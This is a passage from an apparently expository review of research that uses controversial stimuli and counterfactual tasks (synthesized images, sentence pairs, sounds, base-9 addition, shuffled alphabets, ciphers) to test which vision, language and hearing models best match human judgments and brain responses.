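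Researchers have to determine which model was wrong only once, after the search has finished, so they can use a slow and expensive standard such as the judgments of thirty people. They could not consult those people at each of the search's several hundred steps. The search fails if the two models agree on exactly which images belong to each of the two classes, because no controversial image then exists for that pair.

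### Nine models of digit recognition

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. All nine models were trained on it, and their error rates on ordinary test digits ranged from 0.24% to 3.21%.

Most of the models were discriminative, meaning that they learned only to map images to labels. Two of these had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered, within a fixed limit, to cause errors. Two other models were generative. They estimated what images of each digit look like and chose the digit under which the given image was most probable. The more sophisticated one, analysis by synthesis (ABS), used ten small networks, one for each digit. The simpler one, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, scored an image for each digit by how close its pixels were to those of that digit's training examples. The remaining model, a variant of a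 capsule network, reconstructed the image as each digit and chose the digit with the smallest error.

Nine models form 36 pairs. For each pair, the researchers chose 20 high-scoring controversial images, with each digit targeted equally often, for a total of 720. They added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in every image, using a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none.

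To score a model, the researchers correlated its probabilities with each person's ratings across all images and digits, then averaged the thirty correlations. Because people's ratings differ, no model could score 1, so the researchers estimated the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling. They got a lower bound by predicting each person's ratings from the average of the other 29, and an upper bound by using a computer search to find the single set of predictions that scored best.

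| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary digits | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (generative) | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Capsule network, by redrawing | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
| Kernel density (generative) | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ₂ limit | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 |
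| Capsule network | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ limit | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| Small VGG | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |

(VGG is a convolutional design, and ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ are two ways of limiting how much an image may change during adversarial training.)

ABS predicted people's judgments best over the whole set, but every model, including ABS, fell significantly short of even the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The images suggest why the discriminative models did badly. Images synthesized to make two discriminative models disagree were usually meaningless to people, although one model confidently classified the image as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. Images synthesized to make a discriminative model disagree with ABS almost always showed a recognizable digit, which matched ABS's classification.

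On ordinary digits the ranking changed, and both generative models came last. ABS misclassifies only 1% of test digits, so its lower correlation on them probably comes from how it spreads its confidence across digits, not from choosing the wrong one. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of images. Controversial images made up 88% of the test, and when Golan and colleagues simulated other proportions, ABS beat the discriminative models only when the great majority were controversial. They point out that a correct model would do at least as well as its rivals on any selection of images.

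The researchers also tested more mundane explanations for ABS's success. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but a discriminative model made of ten separate networks did not match human judgments any better. Features from a network trained on natural photographs did not help either, and ABS kept its advantage when the search for controversial images began from real digits. Training a VGG network on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs raised its score on controversial images from 0.434 to 0.498, so lack of training on non-digits explains only a small part of the gap.

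### Seven models of object recognition

Handwritten digits are an unusual test of vision because they are simple and made by people. The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. ABS reportedly does not work on photographs like these, so the researchers instead used a hybrid called the joint energy model. It learns to label images as discriminative networks do, but it is also trained to assign high likelihood to realistic images. Before labeling an image, it adjusts its representation of the image in 20 steps to make that representation more likely.

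Seven models form 21 pairs, so at 20 images per pair, a batch contained 420 controversial images, along with 60 ordinary photographs. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with a new batch of controversial images and a new group of 30 people each time, and the results were nearly identical. The table pools both runs.

| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs | All images |
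|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model (hybrid) | 9.7% | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ limit | 13.0% | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ₂ limit | 18.4% | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.7% | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
| Wide-Resnet | 6.2% | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Kernel density (generative) | 61.2% | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |

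The joint energy model predicted people's responses best across the whole set, though again below the noise ceiling, and it also did best on most mixtures of controversial images and ordinary photographs. VGG-16 did best on ordinary photographs alone. On controversial images alone, the joint energy model's lead over the two adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant.

The instructions may have affected these ratings. In pilot runs, some people gave zeros to every image that wasn't a natural photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each image held hints of at least one category, asked them to rate any such hint at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize. So the ratings describe what people can find when told to look, which may differ from what they would report unprompted.

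### From the best model to human vision

Both winners model the distribution of images as well as the labels. One interpretation Golan and colleagues offer is that human recognition includes elements of generative inference, in which the visual system considers what might have produced the image. Kriegeskorte went further in an interview in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, saying that generative computations play an important role in visual recognition. He thinks the brain combines them with fast discriminative ones.

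The best evidence for this view is the comparison between the joint energy model and Wide-Resnet, which share an architecture. On controversial images, the discriminative Wide-Resnet reached 0.162 and the hybrid joint energy model reached 0.351. However, Wide-Resnet has a different training goal and also lacks the 20 adjustment steps, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from each difference.

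The adversarially trained networks are a greater difficulty because they have no generative goal, yet they came within about 0.01 of the hybrid on the images meant to separate the theories. A generative goal and adversarial training may both make a network less sensitive to patterns that people ignore, and this could be why both kinds of network did well on the controversial images. The hybrid's clear advantage was on ordinary photographs, where a purely discriminative network did even better.

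Being generative did not guarantee success either. The kernel density estimator came last in the object experiment, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because the estimator mislabels 61% of ordinary photographs and so represents the theory poorly.

The winners were also only the best of the sixteen models tested, all of which fell below the noise ceiling, and an untested discriminative model might match people more closely than ABS did. Kriegeskorte says in the interview that researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong, though some are less wrong than others.

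Each model was a single trained network, and other copies trained with the same recipe might have behaved differently, as the hundred copies of BERT did. The second group of participants does not resolve this, because they judged new images made with the same seven networks. Golan and colleagues suggest training many copies of each model and comparing the variation in their answers with the variation among people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses controversial digits to study how people's judgments vary and to shift those judgments.

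Even a perfect match between ABS and human judgments would not establish how people recognize things, since a discriminative network trained to copy the outputs of ABS could score the same. The experiments are good evidence against the particular discriminative networks tested, but weaker evidence that people recognize things by generative inference.

### Robust networks and recognizable objects

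Another objection to the meaningless patterns is that ordinary classifiers are trained to tell objects apart, but not to reject images that contain no object. Their confident answers to such patterns do differ from people's, but provide less information about where the networks place the boundary between, say, a lion and a golden retriever.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, built images that avoid this problem. They adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates photograph-like images, instead of editing pixels directly, so that every image contained an object-like form. They searched without gradients, testing 22 candidates at a time, measuring how strongly the two classifiers disagreed on each, and moving towards the better ones for up to 500 rounds.

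All four classifiers had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. The researchers made 1,008 images using eight categories. Ten people judged each image by choosing between the two categories the classifiers had given it. Each classifier agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

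Part of this result follows from the design. Whenever a person picks one of the two categories, exactly one of the two classifiers matches that choice, so the average over all four classifiers has to be close to 50%. Individual classifiers could still have scored well above or below that. In simulations where one classifier did match human judgment, it scored about 86% on its own images, which would leave an average of about 38% for the other three. The result is informative because no classifier stood out, even on images where all ten people agreed.

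The same classifiers did better on images made to divide other pairs, agreeing with people 65% to 72% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Much of each classifier's failure on its own images is therefore specific to that classifier, but a smaller gap between robust networks and people remains. Among the seventeen, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with better agreement with people.

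The method is also asymmetric, because the search exploits each model's weaknesses but cannot do the same to a human observer. People might have weaknesses of their own, which Reznik and colleagues say their experiment cannot rule out. The comparison with the seventeen untargeted networks is fairer because the search did not exploit their weaknesses either.

The study makes adversarial training a less convincing account of human vision, but it doesn't show that a generative model would do better, because it didn't test any. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence that text-to-image models used as classifiers rely more on shape than on texture, much as people do. No one has yet tested whether such models also agree with people on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

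### Six face networks with the same architecture

The models in the contests above differed in architecture, training data and training goal, so a win could not be credited to any one of these. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six networks with the same architecture, VGG-16. One had learned to categorize objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct faces. In each pair, one network learned from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. The sixth had learned inverse rendering, which means recovering a face's 3D shape, surface colouring, expression, pose and lighting from a picture.

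Participants judged how different two faces look by arranging six pairs at a time on a vertical scale from "identical" to "maximally different". A network's prediction for a pair was the distance between its internal responses to the two faces, measured in the layer that best matched the other participants' judgments. Its score was the correlation between its ranking of the six pairs and the participant's.

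The researchers made three sets of 144 synthetic faces and showed each set to a different group of 30 people. They drew the first set at random. In the second set, they spaced the pairs systematically, from identical faces to very different ones, as a careful experimenter might do by hand. A computer optimized the third set to separate the six networks.

The optimization followed Bayesian experimental design, with all six networks equally probable at first. The program assumed each network in turn was the true one and simulated human responses with a copy of it trained from different random weights. It then calculated the true network's advantage, a, as its correlation with those responses minus that of the best rival. The program scored the face set by averaging −e^(−10a) over all six networks and their layers, and adjusted the faces to raise this score.

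The exponential makes the program concentrate on the networks that are hardest to identify. Raising a from −0.1 to 0.1, which turns a wrong identification into a right one, improves the value by about 2.35, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 improves it by only 0.32. The program uses two copies of each network because, with only one, the search could exploit chance features of a single training run. In simulations, faces made with one copy were slightly worse at identifying the true network.

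On the random and systematic sets, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. People's judgments on the systematic set were very consistent, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling, so a researcher who tested only one network would have had reason to think it nearly correct. On the optimized set, the inverse-rendering network predicted judgments better than the other five did, and this result held with a second optimized set and another 30 people.

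The test favoured the winning inverse-rendering network because the optimized faces varied along the dimensions it had learned to estimate. All the faces came from the Basel Face Model, a generator of synthetic 3D faces, and the network had learned to recover that generator's settings. Familiarity with faces from this generator cannot fully explain the win, because two of the losing networks had also trained on them. The researchers planned to repeat the test with a different generator.

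The human rankings alone also do not show that the brain recovers a face's 3D structure, since another procedure could produce the same distances. The researchers note that their result agrees with a 2020 study by Yildirim and others, which compared a similar inverse-rendering model with recordings from inside macaque brains.

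## Sentences and sounds chosen to separate models of language and hearing

Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that the method of controversial stimuli could apply to any sensory process, and two studies have extended it from images to sentences and sounds. Both needed a new kind of search. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it has to change a sentence by replacing whole words. For sounds, a brain scan of a listener records responses at thousands of places, too many for researchers to design a separate sound for each.

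### Nine language models and a choice between two sentences

A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. These probabilities help to predict how quickly people read and how their brains respond, so a language model can serve as a theory of how people process language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023) compared nine such models. The 2-gram and 3-gram models count how often sequences of two or three words occur in a large body of text. Two recurrent networks, an RNN and an LSTM, process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, while the other four use the words on both sides.

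Golan and colleagues showed people two sentences at a time and asked which one they would be "more likely to encounter in the world", in speech or writing. In the image experiments, people rated one image at a time, but a person's rating of a sentence depends partly on the sentences that came just before it. In a paired choice, each sentence provides the context for judging the other, and earlier work had found that such choices give more statistical power than single ratings. People also reported their confidence on a three-point scale.

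In the study's preprint, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) report a final sample of 100 native English speakers in ten groups of ten. Each group judged its own set of 165 pairs of eight-word sentences. In twelve of these pairs, one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other. The researchers replaced 21 participants who got more than one of these twelve wrong.

### Random pairs and selected pairs

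The researchers first randomly paired sentences from Reddit comments. All nine models tended to give the higher probability to the same sentence in each pair, so they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the 2-gram model, which considers only neighbouring words, did quite well.

A program then searched human-written sentences for controversial pairs. In each pair, one model gave only the first sentence a high probability and another model gave only the second a high probability, where "high" meant above that model's median for natural sentences. The pair below separates GPT-2 from ELECTRA. Log probabilities are negative, so a number closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

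| Sentence | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust is generally caused by salt and sand. | −50.72 | −38.54 | 10 |
| Where is Vernon Roche when you need him. | −32.26 | −58.26 | 0 |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 gives the sentence about Vernon Roche roughly 100 million times the probability of the one about rust, but all ten people chose the one about rust. Vernon Roche is a video game character, so GPT-2 may have learned the name from web pages, while the participants may never have heard of him. Their choices are still evidence against GPT-2 as a model of these readers, even if they are poor evidence about which sentence is more common online.

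The selected pairs revealed many significant differences between the models. GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and the 2-gram model did worst. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling.

### Replacing one word at a time

A search through existing sentences can find only the disagreements that someone happens to have written down, so the researchers also had a program rewrite sentences. The program starts from a natural sentence n and two models. It tries to lower the probability under one model, called "reject", without letting it fall under the other, called "accept". Formally, it looks for the sentence s that

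minimizes log p(s | reject), provided that log p(s | accept) ≥ log p(n | accept).

The program picks one of the eight positions and searches a shared vocabulary of 29,157 words. It inserts the word that most lowers the reject model's probability while keeping the accept model's probability at or above its value for the original sentence. It then moves to another position and stops after eight attempts in a row bring no improvement. Transformers are too slow for a full search, so the program estimates which words are promising for them and checks only those. Running the search again with the models' roles swapped gives a second altered sentence.

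In one published example, the program started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". Lowering GPT-2's probability without lowering ELECTRA's produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Lowering ELECTRA's without lowering GPT-2's produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". Because one model's probability could not fall while the other's was lowered, the order of the three sentences is fixed under each model, apart from possible ties for first place.

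| Model | Most probable | Middle | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Diddy … | Luke … | Nothing … |
| ELECTRA | Nothing … | Luke … | Diddy … |

The two models must therefore disagree about the two altered sentences, whatever people think of them. Some starting sentences led to much stronger disagreement than others. The researchers made 100 such triplets for every pair of models and kept the ten most controversial, while making sure the natural sentences ranged from improbable to probable.

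The altered pairs separated the models further than the selected ones had. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were significantly more accurate than the other six models, and every model except GPT-2 was significantly below the noise ceiling. The RNN, the 3-gram model and the 2-gram model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

As with the robust image classifiers, exactly one of the two targeted models matches each person's choice, so the nine models' average on these pairs has to be 50%, and individual models can score below chance. A low score means that people's choices usually matched the other model in the pair. The random pairs had already shown that a model with a low score here would not fall below chance on ordinary sentences.

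Even the best model, GPT-2, made striking errors. It gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log probability of −40.45 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" a lower one, −64.92. RoBERTa and all ten people ranked the second sentence higher.

### Altered sentences that people reject

In the last test, people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version of it. Each altered version was made so that the accept model gave it at least as high a probability as the original. If that model's probabilities matched human judgments, people would choose the altered version at least half the time. They chose it less than half the time for each of the nine models. This happened even when a strong accept model was paired with a fairly weak reject model, so finding a strong model's errors does not require an equally strong reject model.

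However, the search needs a rival model that rates the sentence differently. It works by lowering the probability that one model assigns to a sentence, so it tends to miss a bad sentence that all nine models would rate highly. Golan and colleagues suggest adding other procedures to look for failures that all the models share.

Across all trials, and taking people's confidence into account, GPT-2 matched people's judgments best, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT. All nine models were still significantly below the noise ceiling. As in the first image contests, the models differed in too many ways for the ranking to show which feature of GPT-2 helped. Golan and colleagues note that BERT and XLM, which did worse than the other transformers, were also trained on a task other than predicting words. They suggest that pure word prediction may be closer to human comprehension, but this inference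 is weak because the models' training text was not matched.

The comparison also depends on an assumption about how to calculate a sentence's probability, and a poor method could have made a good model look bad. For GPT-2, the researchers added up the words' log probabilities from left to right. The other transformers have no natural order for this sum, so the researchers hid all eight words, revealed them in a random order, added up the log probabilities, and averaged the totals over 100 such orders.

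They checked this with the same kind of experiment. They built sentence pairs on which their calculation for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA disagreed with a popular alternative, and showed all 120 pairs to 30 new people. Their calculation matched people's choices markedly better, although the alternative had been slightly more accurate on random pairs. An even better calculation might still narrow GPT-2's lead.

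### Later contests between chat models

These nine models are now old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's chat models are far larger and are also trained to follow instructions. Later studies have applied the idea to newer models, but mostly to rank their quality rather than to explain how people read.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared eight chat models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. For each pair of models, a program selected the instructions that produced the least similar answers, while avoiding instructions too similar to those already chosen. People then picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4-Turbo came first overall and Gemini-Pro second. Dissimilar answers are weaker evidence than opposite probabilities, because two quite different poems can both be good, and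 Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting tie contributes little to the ranking.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models, which are networks that score the answers of chat models during training. Each test item was a prompt with two answers. They compared how strongly two reward models preferred the first answer to the second, and picked the items with the largest difference. The models' ranking on these items differed substantially from their ranking on a standard benchmark. One model that had done well on the benchmark came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its items.

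That figure needs the same caution as the below-chance scores for sentences. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, which is what one would expect if the two reward models nearly always preferred opposite answers. The judge was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the ranking measures agreement with Claude and only indirectly with people.

In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant used hand-chosen sentences to test people and five families of more recent language models on seven difficult constructions. The models struggled most with garden-path sentences, which lead a reader towards a wrong interpretation before the end. On the other constructions, GPT-5 reached 93.7% accuracy. Such a test can reveal difficulties that people and models share, but the researchers did not choose the sentences to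 make the models disagree with each other.

### Why two hearing models can tie

Golan and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier report that GPT-2 explained about 100% of the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. They give two possible reasons for the difference. The earlier researchers fitted GPT-2's internal activity to the brain data, which may have picked out a brain-like part of the network even though the network's sentence probabilities are less human-like. A model may also predict responses to ordinary sentences from features that only correlate with the ones people use.

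In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) showed a related problem in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. They compared a standard convolutional network, trained to recognize spoken words against background noise, with a variant made robust by adversarial training.

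The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a network. They fitted the weights on some natural sounds and tested the predictions on others. Across 30 people from two earlier studies, the two networks predicted the responses about equally well.

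The researchers then compared the networks' predictions with each other and found that they correlated almost as strongly as predictions from two fits of the same network to separate sets of sounds. Even if the brain worked like only one of the networks, both would therefore have scored almost the same.

Some arithmetic shows how tightly correlated predictions constrain the scores. Suppose that model A's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with a voxel's responses, and that A's and B's predictions have a correlation of r with each other. B's correlation with the responses must then lie within

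0.6r ± √((1 − r²)(1 − 0.6²)).

| Correlation between A's and B's predictions | Possible scores for B |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 0 | −0.80 to 0.80 |

When r is close to 1, the experiment is almost bound to produce a tie. Recording more people improves the estimate of each score, but only different sounds can widen the possible gap between the scores.

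### Sounds that pull the predictions apart

Skrill and colleagues synthesized a set of sounds by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far the set is from what the researchers want. One part of the loss is the squared covariance between the two networks' predictions for each voxel, summed over all voxels. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. When it is zero, one network's predictions for a voxel can't be used to predict the other's with a linear model.

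Covariance alone would be a bad target because a set of sounds for which both networks predicted the same flat response would have zero covariance but could not help the researchers distinguish the networks. The other part of the loss therefore penalizes predictions whose variance differs from a target of five times the variance for natural sounds. Large predicted swings also make the brain's response easier to detect above the scanner's noise. The researchers deliberately set an ambitious target and did not need to reach it.

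The method looks for a set of sounds on which the two networks disagree about the overall pattern, though they may agree about any single sound. The search for controversial images instead looks for one image that two models classify differently. Because the loss is summed over voxels, one set of sounds can work for the entire auditory cortex.

The researchers called such sounds universally controversial and tested that description on 20 people whose brain data had not been used to synthesize the sounds. The two networks' predictions correlated less for the synthesized sounds than for natural ones in nearly every voxel of each person, and in every voxel of the group average.

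They then scanned six new people, again fitting the weights on natural sounds alone. On other natural sounds, the networks scored nearly the same. On the controversial sounds, the standard network's accuracy fell to near zero across almost the whole auditory cortex, while the robust network did slightly better than it had on natural sounds.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between nine language models because the two networks differ mainly in their adversarial training. But the result depends on each network's fitted weights as well as its features. In natural sounds, features that the brain responds to may occur together with features it ignores, so the fit may have given weight to the wrong ones. Fitting new weights on half of the controversial sounds and testing them on the other half would show whether the standard network lacks the right features or only received the wrong weights.

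The robust network's success also does not show that the auditory cortex works the same way. In the image study by Reznik and colleagues, all the classifiers were adversarially trained, and none stood out as matching people. Comparing two robust hearing networks might likewise expose errors in both. A model can also be tested without a rival. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, compared natural sounds with synthetic ones that a standard model of hearing treats as equivalent. Outside the primary auditory cortex, the brain responded quite differently to the two sets, so the model was missing something there.

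High scores can mislead for other reasons too. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) compared features from language models with brain recordings of people hearing natural language. The features beat a baseline of simple nuisance variables in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of those did they also beat the strictest controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation with the recordings, so this is limited evidence about models that predict brain responses well.

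### Whether strange stimuli test ordinary processing

People rarely encounter a sentence about beheading "a rattles an an antelope" or a cloud of tones designed by a computer, and they may process such inputs differently from ordinary writing and speech. If so, a model could fail on these inputs and still be right about ordinary sentences. Golan and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. When both sentences in a pair are unacceptable, one may be ungrammatical and the other absurd, and people have to decide which fault matters more.

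At least nine of the ten people in a group agreed on 60% of the pairs in which both sentences were synthetic, compared with 52% of the random natural pairs. The low scores on synthetic pairs therefore cannot simply reflect guessing by confused participants. Still, people may not have read the synthetic sentences the way they ordinarily read, since all ten could have fallen back on the same unusual strategy.

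The selected natural pairs are better evidence because people wrote every sentence in them. GPT-2 and RoBERTa ranked highest on these pairs and the 2-gram model lowest, so the broad ranking of the models does not depend on synthetic sentences. But the evidence that every model accepts altered sentences that people reject comes from the synthetic ones.

For hearing, the robust network's performance partly answers the concern that strange sounds switch the auditory cortex to an entirely different process. Its weights came only from natural sounds, yet it predicted responses to the controversial sounds at least as well as responses to natural ones. If the process had been entirely different, these predictions should have failed too. The scans cannot rule out a difference in how people recognize or interpret the sounds, because the study measured only the strength of brain responses.

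How much the objection matters depends on what a model is supposed to explain. A theory has to cover odd strings of words if it is about how people process any string, but not if it is restricted to fluent English. Golan and colleagues suggest using a strong language model to keep a search within a chosen kind of text, such as film reviews or medical questions. This is difficult because every model they tested gave high probabilities to some sentences that people reject.

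## Altered tasks and prompts that test why a language model answers as it does

When a language model adds two numbers or completes an analogy, it may be recalling patterns that were frequent in its training text, or it may be following a procedure that would still work if the rules changed. Ordinary problems rarely separate these explanations, because they follow the same rules as most examples in the training text. A counterfactual task changes one rule of a familiar task so that remembered answers no longer work.

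### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven such tasks and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, then leading models. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions that apply, such as the number base in addition. Most tests vary only x, but Wu and colleagues vary w in ways that keep the general method of solution the same.

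In base 10, 27 + 15 is 42. The units add up to twelve, which is one ten and two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. In base 9 the left-hand digit counts nines. Twelve is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the left column gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The answer is 43. (Converted to ordinary numbers, the sum is 25 + 14 = 39, which is four nines and three.)

| Base | What twelve units make | 27 + 15 |
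|---|---|---|
| 8 | one eight and 4 | 44 |
| 9 | one nine and 3 | 43 |
| 10 | one ten and 2 | 42 |
| 11 | one eleven and 1 | 41 |
| 16 | a single digit, written C | 3C |

A model that had only stored base-10 sums would answer 42 in every row. The sum 23 + 14 would be useless for this test because it needs no carrying, so the answer is 37 in all five bases. Wu and colleagues used the four unusual bases in the table, of which 8 and 16 are fairly common in text and 9 and 11 are not. Bases 8 and 9 are about equally hard, so if a model did much better in base 8, the reason would probably be familiarity.

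A model might also answer 42 because it ignored the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are much easier questions whose answers still depend on the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, 20 follows 18, so a model that gets this right has at least used the new base. They call these checks heuristic because they had to rely on intuition about what counts as easier.

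| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | List positions start at 0 | They start at 1 | Pick an item from a simple list |
| Chess openings | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops trade places | Say where the knights and bishops start |
| Guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings have a different tuning | Name the first three notes on each string |
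| Logic | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises violate it | Say which version of a premise is true |
| Finding subject and verb | English word order | A different word order | Put simple sentences back into English order |

On most tasks the models scored above chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. A model that only recalled answers should have failed almost completely under the changed rules, and a model with a fully general procedure should have done about equally well under both. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures specific to the usual rules.

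This conclusion holds only if the two versions of a task are equally hard. People who understand carrying still add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model lacks a general procedure. The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. If a model answers 42 to the base-9 sum, it has probably used base 10, but an answer of 33 would suggest that it worked in base 9 and failed to carry.

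Correct answers also leave the model's method uncertain. A model could add the digits directly in base 9, or convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back. Both procedures give the correct sum for every pair of numbers, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. Some correct answers may also have come from memory, since base 9 is unusual but not new, and Wu and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the changed conditions were absent from the training text.

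### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have argued about how GPT-3 solves letter-string analogies, such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place on. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on several kinds of analogy, including this one, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. But alphabetical runs of letters are very common in text, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences.

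In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West used an invented alphabet to test whether GPT-3 can reason by analogy without practice. They put a sentence before each problem telling the solver to use an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. In this alphabet, if x y l k changes to x y l w, then b f z t changes to b f z n. They argued that if GPT-3 had this ability, it should do about equally well in any alphabet. They also gave the problems to people, mainly to confirm that the problems were sensible.

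In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models problems that used the ordinary alphabet, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters shuffled, or alphabets made of symbols. On the simple problems, people stayed accurate when the alphabet changed, but the GPT models got much worse. The contrast was weaker on problems that required several further generalizations, since both people and models did poorly on those even with the ordinary alphabet.

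Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) in reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They pointed out that some of the problems combined a shuffled alphabet with larger gaps between letters. In Hodel and West's alphabet, for example, x l w f changes to x l w t if each step skips a letter. Solving this requires finding f in an unfamiliar list and counting two places on. Language models of the time counted badly, so they could have understood the analogy and still given the wrong letter.

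To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which it often used to look up positions in the list. With these programs, it solved the shuffled problems at roughly the human level. Without them, it did significantly worse, about as badly as the critics had found. Webb and colleagues concluded that the failures came from a specific difficulty with counting.

Both sides could thus accept the same low scores and disagree about what they meant. The claim that GPT-4 reasons by analogy implies that it will solve this problem only if we also assume that it can find and count positions in a new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion depends on this assumption, which Webb and colleagues argue is false.

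Lewis and Mitchell had checked part of this by asking the models for the letter just after or just before a given one, and accuracy was generally quite high. They did not test skipped letters, so the reply could still hold for problems with larger gaps. The check is better evidence against the reply on the simple problems, which need only single steps and on which the models still got much worse. Even there, small errors could add up. If a problem required five separate lookups and each succeeded 95% of the time, a model that made no mistake about the analogy would still solve only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the problems.

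The result with programs is not decisive either, because a program can do more than count. The model can use one to turn letters into positions, so that x y l k becomes 1 2 3 4, which is again a familiar sequence. A model that could only continue familiar sequences might then succeed too. Webb and colleagues could answer that choosing to rewrite the problem this way already takes some grasp of its structure. A more direct test would ask the model separately for the relevant position in each problem, and see whether it still fails the analogies for which it counts correctly.

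### What different explanations predict for a cipher

The disputes over base 9 and shuffled alphabets are about how much worse a model does when the rule changes. Researchers can learn more if they vary several factors separately and compare the whole pattern of errors with what each explanation predicts. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) did this with shift ciphers.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "dog" becomes "eph", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "qbt". Moving each letter back by the same amount decodes the message. The shift of 13 is by far the best known online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so training text probably contains many examples of it.

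With a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. A reliable procedure would decode both kinds equally well, because the correct answer depends only on the coded letters and the size of the shift. Familiarity with the cipher cannot explain the difference, since the cipher was the same in both cases.

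In another test, the researchers changed single words in natural sentences before encoding them. One altered sentence was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where "thinking" would be much more common. A model that decodes letter by letter should write "thanking", while one that relies on what sentences usually contain may well correct it to "thinking".
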